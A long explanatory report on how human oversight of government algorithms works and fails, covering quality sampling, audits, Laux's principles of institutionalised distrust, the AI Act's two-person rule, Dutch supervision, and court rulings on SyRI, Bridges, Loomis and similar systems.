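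They think the programme's design was probably to blame. The Board used the reviews to calculate the accuracy rate by which others judged its performance, so each error the attorneys reported made the Board look worse. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Ames had headed the Board's quality review office. The Board claimed 94% accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62% more cases than the year before, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary from the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

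The experiment could have missed one benefit. The judges knew that any draft might be selected, so they may have taken more care over all of them, which a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed cases would not show. Sampling could still measure accuracy, but the result suggests that the people who check the sample shouldn't work for an organisation that needs a good score.

The Board still checks a random sample of drafts each month, but GAO found that it had not fully assessed why common errors happen. GAO also reported that, by late 2024, the Board was developing monthly reports to show judges which of their decisions the court had sent back. Mashaw had complained in 1980 that quality reviewers didn't send disability judges' mistakes back to them.

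### What an overall average can hide

An agency can also analyse all its records for patterns, without reinvestigating any case. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) did this for Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. Its staff turn an employer's requirements into search terms, run the search on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and choose a shortlist from the results. The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. It followed candidates through seven stages, from the employer's request to the final choice.

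Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could easily be chance. The shortlists were less equal:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% |

The overall gender gap in shortlisting also shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although there is no record of anyone deliberately changing the system. The result of a single audit would have depended heavily on the year, so Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring. She works for Eticas, an auditing organisation that could benefit from such a rule, but her figures support it.

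The available data can't explain the gaps, however. They contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and a quarter of the records didn't include gender. The agency didn't record its staff's search terms or their reasons for rejecting people, and TalentClue's ranking method was secret. The cause could have been the software, the staff, differences between candidates or some combination. To investigate further, the agency would have to start recording search terms and reasons for rejection.

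Even half a million records contained little about some groups. Only 285 concerned non-binary candidates, who were shortlisted 3.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for men. That is ten shortlistings, and the 285 records may represent far fewer people, because one person can appear in many records. Candidates aged 55 and over did not appear at all, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Either way, no sample of the agency's decisions could have included them.

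### Moving from every case to a sample

An agency can check every decision at first and move to sampling later. In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, from a short list of products applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that.

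This puts individual review at the start, when it is most useful because nobody knows how the system will perform on real patients. But 500 patients are too few to rule out rare mistakes. By the same rule that applies to testing self-driving cars, if physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they found none in 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 60% chance of not appearing in the first 500 cases.

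Automation bias may also make the AI look more accurate than it is during the early approvals, unless physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. An agency that copied this design for benefits decisions should also make each step depend on the measured error rate and return to checking every case if errors increased.

### People outside the sample

If an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, reviewers who check a sample of 400 will find about 20 of the 5,000 errors. They can correct those, as SNAP's reviewers do, but they can't tell from the sample who was affected by the other 4,980 or so.

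When the errors have a common cause, the agency may be able to find the rest. Once Michigan knew that wage averaging was producing false accusations, it could search its records for everyone whose wages it had averaged. Whether it must then compensate them is a matter for courts, ombudsmen and collective complaints. But if a tired employee misread one payslip, or a model produced the wrong result for an unusual family, there may be no pattern to search for.

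*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge a decision in addition to oversight of the whole system. Sampling could make that right work better. If an agency reinvestigated a random sample of refusals that nobody had appealed, it could estimate how many people had accepted a wrong decision, and whether they were mostly those who found the appeal form hardest to use. Anyone wrongly refused whose file wasn't in the sample would still have to appeal.

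## How should an oversight body be designed if its members may fail?

The quality reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had a reason to overlook errors, since each one they reported made their employer look worse. Giving oversight to an institution doesn't remove unreliable overseers, because institutions are made up of people. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers at every level may be incompetent or badly motivated, and proposes ways to limit the damage.

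### Why democracies plan for failure

The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* (1997) that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. For example, voters can remove a bad leader, and judges can overrule a minister. These powers exist because officials may fail, and they make it safer to trust an official by giving people some protection if she lets them down. Sztompka thought this protection built the most trust when people seldom had to use it.

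The criminologist John Braithwaite similarly argued that people can safely trust each other in daily life if their institutions have enough distrust built into them. Laux quotes his example of a jury, which has twelve members partly because one of them might be corrupt.

Good oversight shouldn't remove all distrust. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical health insurer that uses a risk score to set premiums. Independent agencies have certified the score, but a customer still has reason to be wary, because the insurer makes more money if it overestimates her risk. A benefits office that needs to cut spending has a similar conflict of interest.

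### Four ways that oversight can fail

Laux distinguishes overseers by whether they can influence a decision as it is made. A first-degree overseer can influence it, like the DWP employee who decides whether to pay an advance. A second-degree overseer audits or corrects decisions afterwards, like the federal staff who re-check the states' reviews of food assistance. Laux would sometimes count developers as first-degree overseers too, since whoever sets the threshold for a fraud flag affects every applicant without seeing their files.

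Overseers of either degree may lack competence or have bad incentives, which gives four areas of concern. The examples here are invented:

| | Lack of competence | Bad incentives |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree overseer | A caseworker doesn't understand how the software calculated a claimant's wages | A caseworker with 40 files waiting must justify every disagreement in writing |
| Second-degree overseer | An auditor knows benefits law but too little statistics to find a bias by age | An auditor expects the agency not to rehire anyone who criticises it |

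Training might help the auditor who lacks statistics, but it won't help the one who is afraid of losing a client.

### Laux's six principles

Laux condenses twelve democratic principles from Sztompka's work into six for overseeing AI.

**Justification** applies to all four areas. Laux supports Green's demand for evidence that human oversight works, and thinks auditors should also have to show they are competent. A regulator could give would-be auditors an algorithm with ten planted faults and license only those who found at least eight. The tests would need funding and regular updates, and would work better for faults with a clear answer than for fairness, where Laux warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty.

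**Periodical mandates** are meant to improve the incentives of second-degree overseers. An auditor who hopes for repeat business may go easy on a client, so a law could require agencies to change auditors every three years. This rotation reduces expertise. If an auditor needs a year to understand a complicated benefits system, the agency will have an inexperienced one a third of the time. Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence. But even a competent auditor may want to seem agreeable to the next agency, so it would be safer for a regulator to assign auditors than for agencies to choose them.

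**Collective decisions** make it harder to bribe or pressure an oversight body, because a majority of its members has to give in. They may also make up for individual members' lack of competence, but only under certain conditions. They take more staff time, and members may copy each other's mistakes.

In **limited competence of institutions**, "competence" means legal authority. Oversight bodies may try to expand their powers, and Laux expects other institutions to defer to whichever body seems most expert. A government could separate auditing algorithms from advising agencies on how to build them, and let another expert body challenge the auditors. This would spread scarce specialists more thinly.

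Laux suggests that competition between oversight providers might help, and points out that Airbus and Boeing developed rival approaches to whether pilots can override automation. The comparison is not very convincing, because an airline has strong reasons to want a safe plane, while an agency may prefer the auditor who finds the fewest problems.

**Justiciability and accountability** let people challenge overseers through appeals or in court, which could help with all four areas. A claimant might appeal because nobody properly reviewed her case, or an auditor might have to pay damages for negligence. However, lawsuits are slow and expensive, and overseers who fear being sued may become too cautious. Claimants also need to know how the oversight was supposed to work before they can show that it failed.

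**Transparency** also applies to all four. An agency could publish how its reviewers performed in tests and whether they used AI to do their work, though some details might help people attack a system. The Dutch data protection authority examined how the Tax Administration logs and monitors the use of its systems, and officials planned to give parliament the results only in confidence, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Update AP Toezichtarrangement* (2026).

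Laux argues from political theory and doesn't test these principles on real overseers. He is more confident that the principles improve incentives than that they make anyone more competent.

### When are three people better than one?

Suppose that three auditors each judge systems correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They decide by majority, so the panel is right when at least two of them are. If *p* is each member's chance of being right, the panel's chance is:

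*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.7, this gives 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. But if the members are right only 40% of the time, the panel does worse than any one of them:

| Each member is right | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 84% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% |

Adding members to an oversight body makes its decisions worse if most of the members are usually wrong, and doesn't improve them if the members all make the same mistakes. For example, if three auditors are each right 70% of the time and are always wrong together, the panel is also right 70% of the time.

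Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a vendor's misleading documents fool every auditor in 20% of cases, and each auditor is right in 87.5% of the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall. A panel of three would be right about 77% of the time, and adding members could never raise that above 80%.

Laux recommends choosing members with different backgrounds so that their biases may cancel out, but warns that groups can become polarised or amplify individual errors. Members could write down their own conclusions before hearing anyone else's, and one of them could test the system without reading the vendor's documents.

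### The AI Act's two-person rule

Article 14 of the AI Act has a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition to find someone in a crowd. Once the article applies, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Laux notes that the draft law doesn't explain why biometric systems need two people. He thinks the rule might protect against bad incentives, but he also thinks two people are almost always too few to judge better than one. He would add a third if lawmakers wanted more competent oversight.

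However, two people who must both say yes are not a small panel voting by majority. Suppose that each reviewer confirms 70% of true matches and 30% of false ones, independently:

| Who must confirm the match | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 30% |
| Two people, both of whom must agree | 49% | 9% |
| Two out of three people | 78% | 22% |

The two-person rule misses more true matches but confirms far fewer false ones. If a match could lead to an arrest, that may be a good trade. Requiring a majority of three instead would more than double the number of false matches confirmed. In a search for a missing child, the three-person panel might be the better choice.

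A second reviewer adds little protection if both reviewers share a bias, such as the tendency to accept false matches that London police showed in the research Green cites. It would help to keep the first reviewer's decision from the second. The Act also allows EU or national lawmakers to exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person check where they consider it disproportionate. False matches by these authorities can be among the most harmful.

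### The Dutch algorithm unit

Since January 2023, a unit at the Dutch data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), a letter to parliament from the interior ministry, gives the unit the tasks of identifying risks that cut across sectors, helping regulators work together and helping them agree on what the rules mean. Its planned budget rose from €1 million in 2023 to €3.6 million a year from 2026. The unit publishes regular reports on risks, such as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), which covers AI in hiring.

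These tasks are mostly advisory, but the authority that houses the unit has stronger powers. Under EU data protection law, it can demand information, inspect equipment, stop an organisation from processing personal data and impose fines. It had already acted under that law over a visa algorithm and a tool for detecting student-finance fraud. But it can't easily investigate an algorithm it doesn't know about. In December 2023 the national algorithm register had just over 235 entries, and no law required agencies to use it. The authority had recommended making registration compulsory for high-risk uses.

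The Dutch data protection authority is well protected from political pressure. *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (Zouridis, Leenes et al., 2024) examined its work from 2018 to 2023 and found that it had great freedom and did not answer to the government for its decisions. People can challenge those decisions in court, but that takes time and money.

Funding is a weaker point, because the justice ministry sets the authority's budget. The authority was to receive about €49 million a year from 2025, twice as much as five years earlier, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025). A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy had recommended at least €100 million. The campaign group noyb reports in *The Netherlands* (2023) that the authority had a backlog of 9,800 complaints in 2020. The law firm Hogan Lovells still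 describes the budget as a major challenge in *Dutch DPA sets its course for 2026–2028 with three strategic priorities*.

The authority can get an agency to act without issuing an order, as its dealings with the Tax Administration show. In an August 2025 letter, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it urgently asked the Tax Administration for a plan to test the automated tools that select people and businesses for checks. The plan arrived by the December deadline, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). The authority approved of the decision to start with the riskiest tools and to use teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise.

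This was probably faster than a court case. Still, the plan for testing these tools came almost 14 months after the authority advised the finance ministry, in October 2024, on how the law applied to them. The authority also guides the Tax Administration and assesses its compliance, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025). If an agency follows the authority's advice and the result is bad, the authority has to judge a decision it helped make. Laux's principle of limited institutional competence is a reason to give guidance and assessment to separate teams.

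Zouridis and colleagues found that the authority counted complaints, fines and completed investigations but had no way to measure their effect, so nobody can say how much it protects people. The authority had also broadened its mission from protecting personal data to protecting citizens in the digital world, which they thought was more than it could deliver. They did not evaluate the algorithm unit's work because their time and budget were limited.

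People also disagree about what the authority should do more of. Several of the people Zouridis and colleagues interviewed wanted practical advice and less emphasis on punishment, although some interviewees represented organisations the authority supervises. In their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), the campaign groups Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom asked the authority's new chair for more enforcement. Without a measure of results, neither side can show that its approach would protect people better.

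### Who checks the checkers?

One objection is that a body that checks algorithms needs another body to check it, and so on without end. The Dutch authority and the justice ministry have already disagreed about who should evaluate the authority. The authority commissioned its own evaluation, citing its independence under EU law. The ministry replied that Dutch law made the minister responsible, and that EU law allows outside control of a regulator's spending.

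The authority and the ministry both had a conflict of interest. The authority might have chosen friendly evaluators. The ministry controls the authority's budget, and the authority supervises the ministry's handling of personal data. An evaluation commissioned by parliament would avoid some of these conflicts.

The chain of checkers doesn't have to be endless, because the checkers can check each other. Judges can overturn the authority's decisions, parliament can question the ministry about its budget, and journalists can investigate all of them. Even the evaluation that the authority commissioned found that it had failed to measure results. The authority then agreed to work with the ministry to develop measures of its effectiveness.

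But with so many checkers, each may assume another has done the difficult part. The Dutch parliament asked for an outside check of the Tax Administration's research into how it selected people, including by postcode and surname. Government auditors checked whether staff had followed the prescribed steps and whether the results were traceable. The data protection authority followed the work at its own request, and the Tax Administration involved the national human rights institute. A taxpayer could easily conclude that three outside bodies had found the selection fair, although the auditors had checked only the procedure. To prevent this, the government could name one body to answer each question and publish what that body examined.

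Distrust can also do harm. The political scientist Eri Bertsou argues in *Rethinking political distrust* that citizens' distrust of government threatens democracy, unlike the cautious "liberal distrust" behind constitutional checks. An oversight body that publicised only failures might encourage people to distrust systems that work well. Publishing good results alongside bad ones would help people judge the systems better.

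More checks will also delay useful systems and take up staff time. If three people each spent ten minutes on every one of 10,000 decisions, the reviews would take 5,000 staff hours. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would take 200, and the agency could keep using the system while they worked.

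## What safeguards have courts required of government algorithms?

In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud violated the right to respect for private life, and the government stopped using the system. Until then, the data protection authority could monitor it only in general terms and after the event. Judges in Britain, Germany and the United States have also ruled against government algorithms. Some of their orders halted a system, but others let the agency continue once it had changed its rules or paperwork.

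### What SyRI did

The Dutch system was called SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*. It grew out of earlier projects, including one from 2005 that used households' water consumption to check the living arrangements of benefit recipients in 65 municipalities. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), SyRI got its own legal basis in 2014 and worked like this:

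1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run a project.
2. They sent their records to a separate agency, which replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. The agency's software awarded points for signs of possible fraud and flagged the cases that reached a cut-off.
4. The agency decoded the flagged records, and analysts at the ministry's inspectorate decided which ones deserved investigation.
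5. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of these to the bodies taking part. Police and prosecutors could also ask for it.

The law allowed 17 categories of data, including taxes, property, debts, education, pensions and whether someone had health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

A risk report did not stop anyone's benefit, and officials could not use it as their only ground for a penalty. But it could stay in a register for two years, and the government did not have to tell its subject about it unless she asked.

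The government kept the signs of fraud secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour. It did tell the court that a sign received more points partly for being less likely to occur. That rule is doubtful by itself, because a rare sign can be equally common among honest and dishonest claimants. If 1% of each group rent two garages, for example, renting two garages is not evidence of cheating. The government said its inspectorate had validated the signs, but the judges could not check this.

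### Who was allowed to sue

Five organisations and two writers sued together in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The court accepted four of the organisations as claimants: a lawyers' human rights committee, two privacy and civil-rights groups and an association of independent psychotherapy practices. Dutch law lets such groups sue on behalf of the people whose interests they promote.

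The court ruled that the national council that speaks for benefit claimants could not sue because it had no legal personality. It also ruled that the two writers could not sue because they could not show any concrete link between themselves and SyRI. Such a link was hard to show because the government did not have to tell people when it processed their data. If only individuals could have sued, the secrecy that made SyRI unlawful might also have prevented the court from ruling on it.

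### A fair balance

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so they argued about whether the Dutch state could justify the interference.

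The court accepted much of the state's argument. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, citing undisputed estimates that welfare fraud cost between €500 million and €1 billion. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had produced nothing useful. The court replied that the state did not have to prove beforehand that the system worked, a much lighter burden of proof than the one Green proposes.

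The court found, for two main reasons, that the state had not struck a fair balance between the fight against fraud and the intrusion.

One problem with SyRI was that nobody outside the government could check it. The state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, while the claimants called it a dragnet that used deep learning. The judges could not tell who was right because the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators. They assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it. People who were the subject of a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it without knowing which facts had counted against them.

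Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The state had launched five projects since 2015 and confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court saw a risk that the system would make links based on bias, such as bias related to low income or an immigrant background, but did not find that this had happened.

The state pointed to its analysts, who checked the flagged records for mistakes before the minister issued any reports. The court held that this human check was not enough, because the analysts' method for making the final selection was no more public than the model.

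The other reason was that no independent body had to examine a project before it began. Each participating agency judged whether its own data were necessary, but nobody had to judge the effect of combining them. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate had a seat on that group, analysed the flagged records and could take part in a project. These arrangements raise the kind of incentive problem that Laux describes.

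The state had carried out a data protection impact assessment for the law as a whole, before the EU's current data protection rules applied. The judges did not see why the state hadn't done one for each project, since there had been only five.

The court considered these faults together, so it is unclear which would have been decisive alone. The judges also suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for secrecy. A government could therefore argue that it may keep a fraud model secret as long as an independent body inspects it first. Wisman and Hendrickx (2020), who were involved in the campaign against SyRI, accept in *The SyRI Victory* that government profiling is difficult to reject outright, because much depends on an agency's duties and safeguards.

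### What the court left open

The claimants also argued that a risk report was an automated decision restricted by Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. The court said that a report significantly affected the person concerned, but it did not rule on whether Article 22 applied. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. Having an official sign off at the end may therefore not exempt a system from Article 22.

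The Hague court refused to make the state disclose its risk models, saying that the claimants could use a different procedure to seek disclosure. It also refused to order the state to destroy the data, on the grounds that the request was too general and depended on individual circumstances. The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the four organisations and the people they represented, but it did not expressly forbid SyRI. This covered a broad group, because the court had described one of the organisations, Privacy First, as representing every citizen of the Netherlands.

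The government did not appeal and gave up SyRI. But the court had left in place a more general provision that lets the same agencies share data to fight fraud, and parliament was already working on a broader data-sharing law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act. The Senate passed it in June 2024, and it took effect on 1 March 2025.

The Act differs from SyRI in some respects. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Senate approves Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it covers four existing partnerships. Some deal with organised and financial crime, while the Care and Safety Houses handle complicated cases such as domestic violence. Computable reports that people are notified when the partners exchange their data, which SyRI's rules did not require. Critics still called it the "Big Brother law", and its opponents included FNV and the claimants' council that the Hague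 court had turned away.

Lawmakers changed the bill considerably. According to Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs) deel 1*, the data protection authority, the Council of State (the government's legal adviser) and the human rights institute all had to review it again, and the Council of State concluded that the changes largely met its requirements. A companion law, published in Staatsblad as *Wet van 26 juni 2024 tot wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking* (2024), gives parliament a role before the government adds other partnerships. The SyRI judgment probably encouraged some of this caution, though the bill also drew plenty of other criticism.

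### Face recognition in South Wales

Six months after the SyRI ruling, the English Court of Appeal decided a case about live face recognition. South Wales Police had scanned crowds with cameras and compared the faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued after the cameras scanned him twice, once at a protest. The police did not dispute his right to sue, the issue on which the two Dutch writers had lost.

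Bridges lost in the lower court in 2019 but won on appeal on three grounds. Tomlinson (2020) explains in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable* that the police had breached Article 8 because their use of the technology was not "in accordance with the law". The rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force's data protection impact assessment was also inadequate because it wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe Article 8.

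The third ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their actions might lead to discrimination. The police had no evidence that the software was biased, but they had not properly investigated whether it was. Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty, which backed the case, notes in *Bridges v South Wales Police* that the manufacturer had not given the police the information they needed and that the police had done no proper testing. The court accepted that a company might want to keep its training data confidential, but held that this did not excuse the police from their duty.

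The police also pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges called this an important safeguard but not a sufficient answer, because people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying strangers. This part of the ruling may matter most for other algorithms, because it means an agency can't meet its duty to look for bias in a system by having someone check the individual results.

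The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, but it did not ban face recognition, and it rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning had been disproportionate. The police later resumed scanning under new guidance on watchlists and locations. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published the kind of evidence the police had lacked in court, a test of the software that the South Wales and London forces were using. The test found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the police used. At lower settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often, so the police had a reason not to lower the setting.

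### Police data analysis in Germany

The German Constitutional Court ruled in February 2023 on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police link their databases and search for connections between people. Hesse's police did this thousands of times a year with software from the American company Palantir, but Hamburg's had not started.

The judges based their decision on the right to informational self-determination, a German constitutional right to control the use of one's personal data. They reasoned that analyzing data can intrude more than collecting it, because analysis can produce new information about people, including witnesses, victims and others who have done nothing to attract police attention. The police therefore had to justify the analysis as well as the collection.

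The more the law allows the software to do, the stronger that justification must be. If the law strictly limits the data and methods, the police can use the software for less serious reasons. If the law lets them combine almost any data and search it in complex ways, they need at least specific signs of a danger to something especially important, such as someone's life. Both states had set few limits on the data and methods, and had let the police analyze data to prevent future crimes without such signs.

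The court struck down Hamburg's provision with immediate effect. It gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to write a new one and let its police keep using the software until then under stricter conditions. Hesse amended its law that summer, and its police kept the software.

This ruling sets clearer conditions than the SyRI judgment. The legislature must write the main limits itself rather than leave them to the police, and it can choose to restrict either the software or the situations in which police may use it. An internal policy that officers will review each result would not satisfy either condition.

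### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

American courts have relied on different law, and the people who sued had usually already lost something. Both cases were about care for disabled people under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

Idaho used software to set a yearly budget for the services each adult with a developmental disability could receive. When some budgets fell sharply, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Some of those affected sued in 2012 with help from the ACLU. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the state had violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before a government takes away something a person is entitled to.

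The judge examined the formula as well as the procedures. The state had built the formula from past records but thrown out about two-thirds of them because they were incomplete or contained errors, and the resulting budgets were arbitrary for many people. The letters announcing a cut did not properly explain it, and officials hearing appeals had no clear standard for deciding when to raise a budget. The judge ordered the state to correct the formula, test it regularly, give better explanations and make sure people who needed help challenging their budgets could get it.

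This ruling comes closest, of those discussed here, to what Green wants, because it required the state to show that its tool produced sensible results. But it came after years of litigation. Idaho settled in 2017 and agreed to develop a new method, which also took years. In the meantime, the settlement protected people's budgets from cuts.

Until 2016, Arkansas let nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. It then began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Nurses who thought a result was wrong could not change it.

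In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order stopping the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. State law required the department to give proper notice of a new rule and invite comments. The department had published a notice, but the notice did not make clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. In 2018, a lower court made the ban permanent unless the department properly adopted the method. The judge also blocked the department's attempt to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule.

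The Arkansas ruling required a proper round of comments before the department could use the algorithm again, but it did not require the algorithm to be accurate or fair. The department instead chose a different method, which took effect in 2019. The litigation also uncovered mistakes that the department had missed, including software that mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. A disabled person appealing only her own allocation would have been unlikely to find these mistakes.

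### A warning to judges in Wisconsin

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court also considered a secret risk model, COMPAS, but allowed courts to keep using it. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores at the sentencing hearing and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process because the company that made COMPAS would not reveal how it calculated the scores, and because the scores described groups rather than him as an individual.

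The Wisconsin court answered that Loomis could check the score's inputs, which came from public records and his own answers. The Hague court later took a different view of secrecy, since a person can know that every fact about her is correct and still not know why those facts make her a high risk. The Wisconsin court also relied on the sentencing judge's discretion, but said judges must not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what else supports the sentence.

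Their main safeguard was a written warning that must accompany the scores. It tells judges that:

- the company keeps its method secret;
- the scores rely on data about groups;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority defendants as high-risk;
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- somebody needs to keep monitoring it and adjusting it as populations change.

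The last three are problems with the whole system. A judge who reads the warning can't run a validation study before sentencing a defendant, and she can't know how far to discount the score. The state could have run such a study, but the court did not order it to. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

| Case | Legal ground | What the court did about the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
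| SyRI, 2020 | Private life | Made the provisions behind it non-binding |
| *Bridges*, 2020 | Private life, data protection, equality | Declared its past use unlawful |
| German police software, 2023 | Control over personal data | Struck down one law; set a deadline to replace the other |
| *Armstrong*, 2016 | Due process | Ordered the state to correct and test it |
| *Ledgerwood*, 2017 | Public notice of new rules | Upheld a temporary halt |
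| *Loomis*, 2016 | Due process | Allowed it with a warning |

### The French case

France's family-benefits agency, Cnaf, uses an algorithm to choose which households to investigate. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) reports that the algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and produces more than 13 million scores each month. Having a low income, being unemployed or receiving disability benefits can raise a person's score.

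The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations took the agency to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They want the court to ban the scoring, which they say violates data protection law and discriminates. They argue, among other things, that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination, presumably because most single parents are women. The French ombudsman supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court in October 2025, and ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. The organisations also want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the EU.

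The agency replaced the algorithm in January 2026, while the case was under way, and published the new model's source code on 15 January. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net, it told the court that the code of its current algorithm had to remain secret. The claimants then asked for the code of the model in use when they sued. In February, the case was undecided and La Quadrature du Net (2026) was still waiting for a reply. The coalition had expected a public hearing in the spring.

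Changing the model could weaken the case if the court focuses on software that the agency no longer uses. The claimants prepared for this by presenting evidence about both versions and adding a fallback argument that the agency's decision had become unlawful since they sued. But they might also have hoped for a new model, if it treats people better. Cnaf calls the new model more transparent. It also reports that its offices detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, though the 2025 total covers all their checks and predates the new model.

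The threat of a lawsuit seems to have affected the agency's discussions. Cnaf (2025) records a meeting in November 2025 at which members of its ethics committee discussed why some groups were over-represented among the high scores and what to monitor after launch. They heard that such models carried a high risk of litigation in Europe, and that the alternatives were to select people at random or to justify the targeting very rigorously.

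In May 2026 the Conseil d'État ordered changes to ANEF, the online platform that foreigners use to apply for residence permits in France. Some people could not correct an error or add a document, even when they had been wrongly refused because the authorities had failed to record an earlier permit. According to the Conseil d'État's *Public services* (2026), the state has six months to let users report such errors and correct their applications. The platform doesn't score anyone, but the ruling is a useful precedent because the judges required the state to repair the whole system instead of leaving each applicant to challenge her own refusal.

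### How much can courts do?

A court order can force a government to change how it uses an algorithm, which weaker safeguards often can't do. San Diego's council could ignore its advisory board, and a Canadian department can reject its reviewer's recommendations, but the Dutch government could not simply continue using SyRI after the court ruled against it. A judge can also make an agency explain itself under questioning, which is how the coding errors in Arkansas were discovered.

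But courts are slow. The SyRI judgment came six years after the system got its own legal basis and nearly two years after the claimants sued. An interim order can protect people sooner, as it did in Arkansas, but claimants must usually persuade a judge that waiting would do serious harm. That is easier for someone who has lost her home care than for someone who suspects an agency has scored her. People whose care a state has already cut may also need compensation, which is a separate claim.

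A case needs someone willing and able to bring it. The Hague court ordered the state to pay the claimants' costs but set them at €3,250.51, which can hardly have covered two years of work. Organisations with lawyers and donors led most of the cases described here, so their priorities help determine which algorithms judges examine. These organisations may never notice a harmful system that affects a few hundred people in a small town.

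Secrecy remains an obstacle, though a smaller one in the EU since a Court of Justice ruling in February 2025. In a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an understandable explanation of how the company used her data. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. But the right may not apply if an agency adds a human reviewer with real influence, because the decision is then no longer automated. Individual review could therefore make a system harder to challenge.

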